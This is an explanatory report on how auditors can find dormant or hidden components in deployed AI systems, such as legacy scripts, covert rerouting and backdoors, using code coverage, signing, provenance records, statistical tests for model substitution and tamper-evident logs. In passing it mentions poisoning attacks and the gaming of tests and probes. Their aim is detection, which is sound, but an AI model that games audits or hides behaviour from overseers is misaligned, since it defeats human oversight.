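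The test coverage required depends on how much harm a failure could do. At the lowest level that requires any, the tests must run every statement. At the next level, they must also make each decision in the code come out both true and false. For software whose failure could be catastrophic, they must show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a router uses the older model if traffic is heavy and the question is short. Three tests are enough: heavy traffic with a short question, heavy traffic with a long question, and light traffic with a short question. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests, compared with 1,024 possible combinations.

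DO-178C requires a different response depending on why the tests did not run a piece of code:

| Reason the code did not run | Required response |
|---|---|
| The tests did not cover a requirement fully | Add tests |
| The code does something necessary that the requirements omit | Correct the requirements and test the code |
| The code serves no requirement, which includes dead code | Remove it and work out what needs retesting |
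| The code is deactivated and should never run in this product | Show that nothing can start it by accident |
| The code is deactivated here but runs in other configurations | Test it in those configurations |

The standard calls code that serves no requirement "extraneous". Its examples include legacy code that developers kept by mistake after removing the requirements and tests for it. The benefits assistant's old scripts fit this description well. If the provider argued that it had deactivated script B on purpose, it would have to show that no accidental change could switch the script on. Knight could not have shown this for Power Peg, because Knight's new function used the same flag.

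Few chatbot makers have requirements detailed enough to apply the whole standard, but an auditor can still use its measurement. She can run the provider's existing tests on a copy of the system, record which code runs, and ask for an explanation of the code that doesn't. If the benefits provider ran all its tests at quiet times, the rule for heavy traffic would be among the lines that never ran.

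This method finds code that nobody can explain, but it can miss code that has a false explanation. A company that wants software to behave differently during tests can write a harmless-sounding requirement for the function and a test that runs it. The auditor therefore has to judge whether each requirement makes sense, as car regulators do with the emission control devices that manufacturers declare. High coverage also doesn't prove the code is correct, since a test can run a line with an outdated income limit without checking the result.

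### How large firms find unused code

Large software companies look for unused code mainly to save maintenance work. They find it by combining a dependency graph, which shows what other code each piece relies on, with records of which code has run.

| Company and tool | Evidence the tool uses | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, SCARF | Dependency graph and logs of use | Over 100 million lines deleted in five years |
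| Google, Sensenmann | Dependency graph and a log entry for each program run | Nearly 5% of Google's code in the C++ language deleted |
| Uber, Piranha | Flags that appear stale, with their final values | Around 2,000 stale flags removed |

Meta's *Automating dead code cleanup* (2023) explains why both kinds of evidence are needed. The dependency graph can miss a function that the program looks up while running, but the logs show whether users still request the web address that leads to it. Meta first examined each piece of code separately and later analysed the graph as a whole, which also finds groups of old functions that call one another but that nothing else calls. This change increased the dead code removed from one of its largest code bases by nearly 50 per cent.

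Meta's two published figures for how much code SCARF deleted are hard to reconcile. The company's post gives more than 100 million lines over five years, in over 370,000 change requests. The abstract of *Dead Code Removal at Meta* (2023) gives more than 104 million lines "in the last year alone". Both can be right only if nearly all the deletions happened in the final year.

Google logs every run of its internal programs (Norman, 2023). If a program has not run for a long time, a tool called Sensenmann proposes deleting it, along with any code that only that program uses. Norman's team could not count automatic tests as evidence of use, because Google keeps testing old code for as long as it exists. An auditor who asks for usage records also has to separate tests from real use. If the benefits provider still tests script B every night, a log that mixes the two will make the script look active.

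Given a feature flag and its final value, Uber's tool Piranha deletes the check and the branch that can no longer run, then sends the change to the flag's author for review. Between December 2017 and May 2019, it prepared changes for 1,381 flags, and engineers accepted 65 per cent of the changes unaltered. Those flags were 17 per cent of the total, which implies about 8,100 altogether. A reviewer could work through a list of that length, although testing every combination of the flags would be impossible.

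Deleting code by mistake can break a product, and Meta acknowledges that some mistaken deletions have reached its live systems. It therefore also searches for text that mentions a piece of code and keeps the code if it finds any, even though this leaves some dead code in place. An auditor loses only time by examining a harmless function, so she should ask for the longer list of candidates that the company had before it took such precautions.

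A search for dead code alone would miss an old component that is still used occasionally, even though an auditor would consider it dormant. *Automating product deprecation* (Meta, 2023) considers an old product that still receives one request a day, and concludes that when to delete it is a business decision. Live code can also look unused in logs. For example, a branch that runs only on 29 February will show no activity for almost four years at a time.

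The published figures count the code that tools removed but not the code they missed, so none of them gives a detection rate. They suggest that leftover code accumulates even in companies with the means to remove it. *Code Improvement Practices at Meta* (2025) found that engineers devoted over 14 per cent of their changes to improving existing code, and some of this work targeted accumulated dead code. A small provider without such a programme has probably kept more old code relative to its size.

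### Why code coverage says little about weights

The code that runs a language model mostly multiplies and adds large tables of numbers. In a dense model, which uses all its layers in full for every token, nearly all of these operations run on every prompt. The main exception is the table that converts tokens into numbers, where the program looks up only the rows it needs. A single question to the benefits assistant's main model can therefore produce almost complete code coverage.

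That coverage result would be the same with or without the employer behaviour. In ordinary code, a rule about an employer would be a branch, and a coverage report would show that the branch never ran if no test named the employer. The model runs the same multiplications for every resident, so a coverage report can't show that the employer case went untested.

Researchers have tried to measure something more informative. DeepXplore, a testing tool that Pei and colleagues presented in 2017, counts a neuron as covered if its output rises above a chosen threshold in at least one test. Neuron coverage is then

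number of covered neurons / total number of neurons

Pei and colleagues found that a few inputs could run all of a network's code while activating about a third of its neurons or fewer. Neuron coverage can therefore distinguish test sets with identical code coverage.

However, raising neuron coverage did not reliably improve tests. Harel-Canada and colleagues reported in 2020 that tests designed to increase it found fewer faults, looked less natural and produced a less balanced range of outputs. Their experiments used models far smaller than those behind commercial assistants, so the results may not hold for large language models.

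More basically, high neuron coverage cannot rule out a hidden behaviour because it counts neurons one at a time, and the behaviour may depend on a combination of them. Suppose, in a simplified model, that one neuron responds to questions about rent and another to the employer's name. A test about rent activates the first, and a test about job vacancies activates the second, so both count as covered. But the wrong answer appears when a question about rent also mentions the employer, and no test has included such a question. Testing pairs of neurons would catch this case, but a network with 10,000 neurons has about 50 million pairs, and a learned condition may involve many more than two neurons.

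Some models, called mixture-of-experts models, run only part of their weights at a time. Many of their layers contain several smaller networks, called experts, and a learned router selects a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, an open model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for any one token. An auditor with white-box access can record which experts ran during the tests and compare this with real use. If an expert runs often in real use but rarely ran in the tests, that would be a good reason to test more widely.

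Even a test that activates every expert would not show that hidden behaviour is absent. Developers usually train such models to spread tokens fairly evenly across experts, so a varied set of texts will probably reach most experts quickly. A learned condition can also be in an expert that runs all the time, or in the parts of the model that process every token.

### When the inspected code is not what runs

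Knight's new code was correct and did not contain Power Peg, but one server still had the old version. An inspector who read only the new code would have missed it. Inspectors therefore also need proof that the running copies match the source code, which depends on provenance records. Even when they match, the compiler can introduce faults. In Anthropic's case, the faulty operation gave correct results on ordinary processors and wrong ones on TPUs. For the most critical aircraft software, DO-178C requires additional checks when a compiler adds instructions that nobody can trace to the source code.

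Some of the system may also run on another company's computers. If the benefits provider rents its main model, its own code contains little more than a model name and a web address, and the inspector cannot examine the supplier's routers, filters and system prompts. Even within one company, the code may not include the settings. Uber's apps request each flag's value from a central system when they start, so the app's code lists the possible behaviours but not the one a particular user will get. The inspector needs a copy of the central system's values from the same moment as the code.

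Those values can change soon afterwards. The software platform GitHub says in *How we ship code faster and safer with feature flags* (2021) that it can disable a flag within seconds. Changing a system prompt is similarly quick, and Lucas Hansen, a cofounder of the non-profit CivAI, told Fortune (2025) that doing so can alter an AI's behaviour without a full update. Code also changes quickly. Grubic, Clarke-Lauer and colleagues (2023) found that, among Meta's services that run in containers (a standard way of packaging software), 55 per cent of the installation pipelines released every code change as soon as it passed automated tests. Another 42 per cent released changes on a fixed schedule, mostly daily or weekly, without manual approval.

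An inspection of such a service could be out of date the same day. The auditor can ask the provider to save the code version, the settings and the assembled prompt at each release, and then examine only what changed. This reduces the work, but Knight's case suggests comparing every server as well as every release.

The provider can also delete old code so that no later settings change can reactivate it. For script B in the benefits assistant, deletion protects residents better than a note that the flag is off. Deletion still requires fresh tests, because other parts of the system may have unrecorded dependencies on the script. Anthropic removed a workaround that looked unnecessary and only then found that it was still needed.

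## What provenance records and logs can show

An inspector who has read all of the benefits assistant's code still needs to check that the servers run that code and find out which parts of it have run. Provenance records show whether the running system matches the recorded one, and logs show what the system did while it ran.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one of a model's billions of weights gives a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that have the same hash under a modern hash function. If a provider records the hash of every file it approved, an auditor can hash the files on each server and compare the results with that record. At Knight Capital, this check would have identified the server that still had the old code.

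A hash does not show who recorded it, so developers also sign their files. The developer creates a signature with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source software security, maintains a format for these signatures called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the signing tool first writes a manifest listing the path and hash of every file in the model's folder, then signs the manifest, so one signature covers all the files. OpenSSF recommends checking the signature when someone uploads the model to a public library, deploys it, or uses it to make another model.

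Anyone who steals a long-lived signing key can sign anything with it. To limit this risk, Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a certificate that lasts only long enough to sign one model. The signing software also records each signature and certificate in a transparency log, where the company can notice a model that an insider signed without permission.

Large companies have begun to use the format. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF (2025) announced the specification in June 2025, and its *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's model library Kaggle has integrated it. The signing software is still at an early stage, and its newest release as of May 2026, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), was labelled "Alpha".

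A valid signature proves that the files have not changed since the key holder signed them, but not that they were clean when signed. Help Net Security reports Microsoft's warning that a compromised development pipeline could give someone the access needed to alter weights, which could happen before signing. A signature also doesn't reveal bad training data. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) reports that a security researcher placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and that the text later let users get around the model's safeguards. If DeepSeek had signed the finished model, every later check of the signature would still have succeeded.

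A signature covers only the files in the manifest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations with the same weights. Fable 5, the public version, has extra safeguards that can block a request or pass it to another model. The hash of the weights is identical for both, so an auditor cannot use it to tell which one is deployed. She also needs hashes of the prompts, filters, routing rules and settings.

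### Bills of materials and lineage

A bill of materials lists the parts of a product. For an AI system, it can include the software, the base model, the training data sets and the code each part depends on. The two main formats are CycloneDX, which added fields for machine-learning models in 2023, and SPDX, which added profiles for AI and data sets in 2024. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a discussion among the signing tool's developers, ralphbean distinguishes this list from the signature, which protects the files, and from a build record in the SLSA format, which describes how the model was made.

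The EU's AI Act does not explicitly require an inventory of components. The closest existing document is a bill of materials, but someone has to fill it in, and a provider can enter the name of any base model. In an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, Sharif points out that the CycloneDX and SPDX formats record a model's ancestry without any cryptographic check that the entry is true. Sharif is arguing for a new scheme and so has an interest in finding fault with the old ones, but this point is easy to verify.

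Sharif's remedy is to link the records. At each step from training data to finished model, the developer signs a statement that refers to the statement for the previous step. The benefits provider might start with a commercial base model, fine-tune it on old case files, add an adapter for one county, and then store the weights at lower precision. The record for each step should include the hashes of its inputs and outputs. If the provider fine-tuned the model twice but recorded only the second round, the hash of that round's input would not match any recorded output, and the auditor would know where to ask questions.

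An adapter needs its own entry in the provenance record if the serving software loads it separately, because the base model's hash stays the same while the answers change. If an engineer merges the adapter into the weights, the hash changes, and the auditor has to repeat the merge to confirm that nothing else changed.

Comparing weights with a reference model also depends on these records, because the comparison cannot reveal a behaviour that both copies share. The auditor should check the reference against a hash that the model's developer published at release, and get that hash from a source the provider does not control.

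Banerjee and Aarne also call for auditable records of which data a developer used and where it came from. They cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Sampling alone is a poor substitute for these records because it can easily miss so few documents. If the 250 were in a collection of 10 million, a random sample of 10,000 would contain at least one of them only about 22 per cent of the time. With a complete record of sources, an auditor who later learns that a website was compromised can look up whether the model trained on it.

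### Rebuilding the software and attesting the hardware

Reproducible builds let an auditor check that a running program came from the source code she read, which a hash of the program alone does not show. If the same source code and tools always produce an identical file, she can build the program herself and compare its hash with that of the running program. Several Linux distributions already build most of their packages this way. The method cannot reveal a fault in a compiler that both parties use, such as the fault that affected Anthropic's models in 2025.

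Repeating the training is not a practical way to check a large model's provenance record. The chips can add numbers in a different order on each run, and the small rounding differences accumulate, so two runs with the same setup rarely produce identical weights. Repeating a large run would also cost far too much. An auditor can still repeat steps that take little compute, such as merging an adapter or converting the weights to lower precision.

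Hardware attestation shows what software a particular machine has loaded. The processor hashes the software as it starts and signs the result with a key built into the chip, and the auditor compares the signed hash with the approved one. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all sell chips that can do this. The result covers one machine, so a provider could attest a clean server and send some requests to another. To prevent that, each answer would need a signature that ties it to the machine and model that produced it. Sharif says that no production system provides this. Mathematical proofs of a computation would remove the need to trust the hardware, but they are very slow to produce. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) cites a 2022 method that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image model.

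### Testing which model answers

Outsiders who can't inspect the servers can compare the answers from an interface with answers from the model that the provider claims to use. Gao and colleagues treat this as a statistical comparison of two samples. The auditor sends the same prompts to a trusted copy of the model and to the interface, collects several answers to each prompt from both, and calculates a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

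MMD = S(reference, reference) + S(interface, interface) − 2 × S(reference, interface)

Here S is the average similarity of two answers to the same prompt. Gao and colleagues measured it by counting the positions at which both answers have the same token or character. Suppose two answers from the same source match at 12 positions on average, but answers from different sources match at only 9. The distance is then 12 + 12 − 18 = 6, whereas it would be close to 0 if one model had written everything. (The paper rescales the counts, so its distances are much smaller numbers.)

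A program can test whether chance could explain the distance by shuffling the answers between the two samples many times and recalculating the distance each time. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles give a distance at least as large as the original, the auditor concludes that the sources differ, with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent.

The test used 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, or 250 answers from each source. It detected altered versions of the claimed model in a median of 77.4 per cent of trials. The alterations were lower numerical precision and watermarking, which adds a statistical mark to the text. The test was much weaker when the precision was only slightly lower. It always detected a swap for an unrelated model, but it told Llama 3 from Llama 3.1, both with 8 billion parameters, only 76 per cent of the time. The last comparison matters most for detecting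 legacy components, because a leftover model is often an earlier release of the current one.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints (addresses that serve one model) from nine companies and flagged 11. At the 1 per cent false alarm rate they used, chance alone would produce less than one flag on average. A flag means that an endpoint's answers differ from those of the published model. The cause can be lower precision, a setting the company implemented wrongly or a different model. Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of one Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Providers have had more than two years since then to change these endpoints. Gao's co-author Liang is also a co-founder of Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. Gao and colleagues disclose this and say the company did not see the results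 before publication.

The comparison requires trusted answers from the claimed model. If the model's weights are public, the auditor can run her own copy. If the model is closed, she can save its answers during the audit and repeat the test later. This shows whether the service has changed since the audit, but not whether it was running the claimed model at the time of the audit.

A related method needs only one answer per prompt from the suspect service. According to *DiFR* (2025), the auditor compares this answer with typically 100 from their own copy of the model and ranks it by how probable its tokens are under that copy. If the models are the same, the answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which introduced the method, tested it on cases where the model was run at lower precision, trained further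 or replaced entirely.

### When only some requests go elsewhere

The older model in the benefits assistant answers only 2 per cent of requests, and partial replacement is harder to detect. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask a service many times for random digits or short random strings. Models are bad at being random, and each has its own bias. A program marks every reply that would be unusual for the claimed model. If ε is the share of requests that go to the substitute, the expected share of unusual replies is

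(1 − ε) × a + ε × q

where a is the rate for the claimed model and q the rate for the substitute. The auditor measures both rates in advance and can then work back from the observed share to ε.

Suppose that 1 per cent of the claimed model's replies are unusual, compared with 50 per cent of the substitute's. If 30 per cent of requests go to the substitute, about 16 per cent of all replies will be unusual, and roughly 25 queries give a 90 per cent chance of detection at a 5 per cent false alarm rate. If only 2 per cent of requests go to the substitute, just under 2 per cent of replies will be unusual, and the auditor needs about 1,300 queries for the same result. The number of queries rises so steeply because about half of the unusual replies then come from the claimed model itself.

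In their own trials with commercial models, Zhang and colleagues detected 30 per cent replacement 85 per cent of the time, with false alarms in 1.7 per cent of honest cases. They tested only pairs of models that their method could separate well, so the average detection rate across all pairs would be lower.

One reason these tests can fail is that honest providers run the same model in different ways. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that providers choose their own randomness settings, default prompts and serving software, usually without documenting them, and that a comparison with a single reference set-up does not distinguish these choices from substitution. Zhang and colleagues flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers offering the same model, and traced the differences to numerical precision and low-level software. Published false alarm rates may not account for this variation. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving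 What It Claims?* (2026), which covers 16 models, counts a false alarm only if the honest service uses the same configuration as the reference.

*Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) reports that a model's output becomes an unreliable guide to its identity when the service changes models partway through a long conversation, because the new model picks up traits of the earlier one from the existing text. Zhang and colleagues also cite work in which researchers trained a weaker model to imitate the test results of a stronger one.

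Zhang and colleagues assume that a service picks requests for the substitute at random, which is the most serious limit for finding dormant components. The benefits assistant uses its older model only under heavy load, so 1,300 queries on a quiet Sunday would all reach the main model. Similarly, asking for random digits will never trigger a rule that reroutes requests about other subjects.

### Rerouting that providers document

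Anthropic's Fable models pass some requests to other models. Classifiers check each request and everything else the model reads, including files and search results. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that flagged requests about biology and chemistry go to Opus 5, and those about offensive hacking techniques go to the older Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's own apps, the user sees a notice, and the answer is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it. Companies that build products on the API have to turn on this fallback themselves. If they don't, flagged requests are refused.

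OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar arrangement from earlier in 2026. Monitors rerouted suspicious requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2, and customers could see in their request logs which model had answered. Partly because some legitimate security work looked suspicious, OpenAI set up a programme that let verified users keep using GPT-5.3-Codex.

A model's name may not show that safeguards have changed how it performs, as an earlier version of Anthropic's policy illustrates. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the original system card of 9 June 2026. Fable 5 would still handle requests about developing advanced language models, but safeguards "not visible to the user" would make it less effective, for example by changing the prompt or adding a small set of trained weights. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic.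 Willison reports that after researchers protested, Anthropic apologised and said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 instead. The card's changelog lists the new design under 11 June.

Under the original design, a log of the model's name would have correctly recorded Fable 5. A hash of the main weights would have matched, and a test with ordinary questions would not have revealed the safeguard. A random sample of traffic would need about 10,000 requests for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one affected request, and a customer who never asked about the subject would have had no affected requests. The system card, which ran to more than 300 pages, disclosed the safeguard. To tell whether it had affected a particular answer, an auditor would have needed a log of what the surrounding software did to the request.

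### What a log entry needs

A log can reveal a dormant part only if each entry identifies everything that shaped the answer. The table lists the necessary fields, using the benefits assistant as an example.

| Field | Example | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Version or hash of every component that ran | Main model, prompt, adapter, filter | An older model, or a prompt that nobody approved |
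| Settings in force | Flag for old eligibility rules: off | The second old script, once someone turns the flag on |
| Route taken, and the reason | Older model; queue too long | The rule for heavy load |
| Filters applied | Output filter replaced the reply | A filter that hides what the model wrote |
| Tools called, with versions | Eligibility script of March 2028 | Answers based on outdated income limits |
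| Count for each branch of code | Branch 212: no runs since release | Any rule that starts to act after a long silence |

A branch counter is a number that goes up by one whenever the program takes a particular path. It contains nothing about the user, needs almost no storage, and can be kept for as long as the system exists. An auditor can list the counters that are still at zero or have reached only one or two. A zero doesn't show that the branch is dead, since the condition that triggers it may not have occurred yet.

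Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a detailed record, parts of which a customer can easily lose. Each response names the model that answered, and a list of attempts includes any model that declined. A marker gives the category that caused the switch. For about an hour afterwards, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the fallback model. Those responses have no marker because no model declined them, so a program that counts markers would miss them. If a model stops partway through a streamed reply, the opening message still names the original model, so a log that saves only that message would name the wrong one.

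Test records need the same fields. UK AISI's published evaluation software has an option to continue on a fallback model after a refusal. If a tester uses that option and records only the final score, that score may combine results from two models.

### Logs that show tampering

Someone who wants to hide a component or an embarrassing fault may later edit the log. Banerjee and Aarne call for "tamper-proof logging" and consider such defences underdeveloped. Engineers usually aim instead for a tamper-evident log, which can be altered, but any change leaves a trace.

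The usual way to make log tampering detectable is a hash chain. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so if someone changes or deletes entry 500, the hash stored in entry 501 no longer matches. An operator with full control of the log could hide the change by recalculating every later hash. To make this detectable too, the operator sends the latest hash to an outside party, such as the auditor, every hour. The operator then cannot rewrite anything older than an hour without contradicting a hash that the outside party already has.

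The hash chain can stay intact after a lawful deletion. If the provider stores a hash of each resident's question in the chain and the question itself elsewhere, it can delete the question after six months without breaking the chain. But the chain protects only what the software logged. If the software omitted an event or recorded the wrong model name, the chain will still be intact.

### Privacy and storage

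To find the employer-related behaviour, an analyst has to sort residents' questions by employer, so the log must contain the questions. Those questions also include incomes, addresses and family circumstances, which the benefits office has good reason to delete. Privacy controls on users' data similarly slowed Anthropic's investigation of its 2025 faults.

Providers can reduce the conflict by storing less. Anthropic stores a hash of each conversation, and no message text, to remember which model should continue it. The hash identifies the same conversation again, but an analyst can't search hashes for patterns she didn't anticipate. Hashing also protects short, predictable facts poorly. Anyone with a list of the county's 2,000 employers could hash each name and see which one matches.

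Storage is a concern mainly for very large services. If the full text of a request and its supporting documents takes 20 kilobytes, a benefits office with a million requests a year would need 20 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick. A service with a billion requests a day would need 20 terabytes a day, or about 3,600 terabytes for six months. Technical fields, at one kilobyte per request, would add 5 percent to these figures.

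A sensible compromise is to keep counters permanently, technical fields for several years, and text for a few months. The provider can also keep the full record for longer whenever a rarely used branch runs. These runs are few, so keeping their records takes little storage and has little effect on privacy, but someone must have given the branch a counter beforehand.

### How long to keep a log

Suppose that a component acts once a year on average, at random times, and that the provider keeps its logs for six months, the minimum under the AI Act. The expected number of activations in the retained logs is 0.5. If activations are independent of one another, the chance that the logs contain at least one is

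1 − e^(−0.5) ≈ 39%

In general, the chance of at least one activation during the retention period is 1 − e^(−rT), where r is the average number of activations a year and T is the retention period in years.

| Average frequency | 6 months of logs | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once a month | 99.8% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| Once a year | 39% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
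| Once in five years | 10% | 18% | 45% | 86% |

An auditor who finds nothing in six months of logs has learned little about whether the system contains a component that acts once a year. If she initially thought there was a 10 per cent chance that it did, her estimate should fall to about 6.3 per cent. Three years of clean logs would reduce it to about 0.6 per cent, provided she would recognise an activation when she saw one.

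Real activations often come in bursts. If an outage every five years triggers five activations in one afternoon, the average is still one a year, but six months of logs have only about a 10 per cent chance of including a burst. If a component runs on a fixed date each year, the date of the inspection determines whether six months of logs include that run. The auditor can avoid this problem by asking for the counters or inspecting twice a year.

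### What nobody chose to record

A program logs only what programmers have told it to log. Engineers usually add logging where they expect trouble, and they don't expect it from a component they have forgotten. For example, if an engineer added a rule as a quick fix to send requests to another model under heavy load, they may never have added a line to record its use. The log would then list the main model for every request if the program copied the model's name from a settings file instead of from the server that replied.

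Automatic tools can add a counter to every branch, so designers don't have to identify which ones matter, though this slows the program down. These counters do not help detect the employer behaviour, because the benefits assistant uses the same model, settings, route and tools whether or not a resident names the employer. Each of those fields in the log entry therefore looks normal.

An auditor can rely less on what the designers chose to record by comparing the log with records that someone else made for another purpose. For example, Anthropic also bills from its list of attempts, so a customer's invoice will include charges for a fallback model even if the customer's own log omits it. A cloud company's bill would show that the benefits provider was paying for a server with an older model on it. If the log contains no requests to that server, either the server is idle or the log is incomplete.

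## What an audit would need, and who could carry it out

Server logs, source code, model weights and cloud bills can each reveal parts of a system that the others don't, but an auditor can use them only if the provider agrees to share them or is legally required to. Several groups of researchers have proposed what auditors should receive. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies, on terms that fall short of most of these proposals.

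### Why questions and answers are not enough

Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs both white-box access and the material around the model. Black-box results depend heavily on which questions the auditor thinks to ask. A developer who knows the questions can also change the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking a language model to explain its decisions does not help much, because its explanations often do not match how it produced the answer.

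White-box access can sometimes provide evidence that a behaviour is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an assistant flatters users according to their politics. If no classifier can tell from the model's internal activity whether a user is conservative or liberal, the model is probably not adjusting its answers to the user's politics. This argument would rarely work for the benefits assistant's employer behaviour, because the employer's name is in the resident's question and the model almost certainly represents it. The auditor would have to show that the name has no effect on the answer.

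Source code, internal test results and deployment details also help auditors. The test results show an auditor what the developer has already examined, so she can spend her time elsewhere. For legacy components, the code usually matters more than the weights. But Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, and it is wrong for a script that a disabled flag keeps from running, since no output can reveal it. Both sides have an interest in the question, since Google develops AI systems and three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates models for AI developers.

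The paper also recommends that every audit report state what access the auditor had. Otherwise, a reader cannot tell whether an auditor who found no problems had read the routing code or only asked the chatbot questions.

### The audit gap

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) compares two levels of access for each law or guideline: A, the level that the accepted evidence assumes, and V, the level that independent evaluators can routinely get. The scale runs from behavioural tests through documents, grey-box access and white-box access to inspection by state officials with special legal powers. An audit gap exists when V is lower than A.

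Researchers rated 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks green, amber or red. Green means that independent evaluators can already check the relevant claims, amber that special arrangements could give them the access they need, and red that they lack that access on any large scale.

| Rating | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 3 | California's SB 53; the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight and conformity assessment |
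| Amber | 16 | The EU AI Act's rules for models with systemic risk; South Korea's AI Basic Act |
| Green for some claims, amber for others | 1 | Singapore's AI Verify |
| Not rated | 1 | A United Nations resolution |

The ratings depend a good deal on judgement. SB 53 and the EU's rules for models with systemic risk have the same access code (behavioural tests plus documents), but one is rated red and the other amber. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the legal texts and relied on secondary sources for the rest. They mention four red entries in their discussion, but their table has three.

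It is also debatable whether these laws require proof that a model has no hidden objectives. By the paper's own account, SB 53 explicitly requires risk reports and incident notices. The demand for proof is the paper's interpretation of what would make those reports meaningful.

The ratings rest on the argument that passing tests cannot establish the absence of a hidden property, and that argument is stronger than the count. Singapore's scheme does best because tests can settle most of its claims, such as how well a system handles specified inputs. Seth and Sankarapu recommend that laws separate claims that tests can settle from claims that a hidden property is absent, and require different evidence for each.

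### A short audit in a sealed environment

Seth and Sankarapu also propose a way to get some of the missing evidence without releasing a model's weights. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer whose contents outsiders cannot read or copy. The audit would work as follows:

1. The provider makes a claim that an auditor can check on examples, such as that the model refuses detailed requests for help with biological weapons.
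2. The provider supplies a probe that detects such requests in the model's internal activity, an experiment showing which parts of the model produce the refusals, and a comparison showing that they emerged during safety training.
3. The auditor or another independent body sets minimum scores in advance. The probe, for example, must rank a relevant prompt above an irrelevant one at least 95 per cent of the time.
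4. The auditor repeats the experiments inside the sealed environment, within a fixed computing budget such as one day on one Nvidia H100 chip.
5. The auditor publishes the outcome, even if the experiments fail.

Seth and Sankarapu would like a 72-hour audit of this type to produce, by 2028, a certificate that a provider could submit under the EU's AI Act. They consider probes and small-scale experiments feasible today on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For models with 405 billion or more, running the full procedure in a sealed environment is still too slow and takes too much computing power to be practical.

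Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection to their plan is that a probe can score well while measuring something that plays no part in the behaviour. They reply that agreement between three independent kinds of evidence is harder to produce by accident or by gaming, and that governments should narrow the claims they ask for if a trial fails. Both work at Lexsi Labs, an AI firm that could benefit if regulators began to require such evidence.

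As a way to find hidden components, the plan has a more basic limit, because the audit begins with a claim that the provider chose to make. A provider could claim that an employer's name never changes the benefits assistant's answer, and an auditor could test that. But a provider that doesn't know the name can change the answer has no reason to make the claim. Regulators could get around this by writing a standard list of claims for each type of system. Even then, the sealed environment would contain only the model, so the audit would not cover the old scripts or the routing rule.

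### Auditing the model and its training data together

Banerjee and Aarne recommend combining white-box tests with audits of the training data, since each can supply leads for the other. An odd response from the model, for instance, gives the auditor something to search for in the data, which is easier than looking for every kind of harmful example at once.

One proposal is to run black-box and white-box tests on saved versions of the model throughout development, and to keep a signed record of each version's training data and results. An auditor who found the employer behaviour could then test earlier versions to see when it first appeared. If it was absent before the provider trained the model on old case files and present afterwards, those files would be the most likely cause. Under the same proposal, companies would also check periodically that the model answering users matches the approved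 one, and require more than one person to authorise a release.

Data audits have serious limits at the scale of a frontier model. Training sets can contain trillions of tokens, and even a filter that removes 99.9 per cent of planted text may leave enough to affect the model. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that finds examples whose influence is invisible in the text itself. The benefits provider's case files are much easier to audit, because an analyst can compare outcomes for residents who are similar except for their employer.

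Some compromised models will pass any audit, so Banerjee and Aarne would also monitor models in use and restrict what those models may do. Their proposals address deliberate tampering with the most advanced models, but an audit of the data can expose a rule introduced by accident just as well.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how far to trust an audit. Each level adds to the access granted at the level below. The paper acknowledges that its cost estimates are very uncertain.

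| Level | Typical access | What it could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Black-box access to several versions, next-word probabilities, and some internal information | Undisclosed systems and any intentional concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Grey-box access, internal records, and interviews across several departments | Problems in systems that the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
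| AAL-3 | White-box access to all models, training data, and authority to examine any system | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Tamper-evident logs, several independent teams, and short-notice inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 it described AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible with existing methods.

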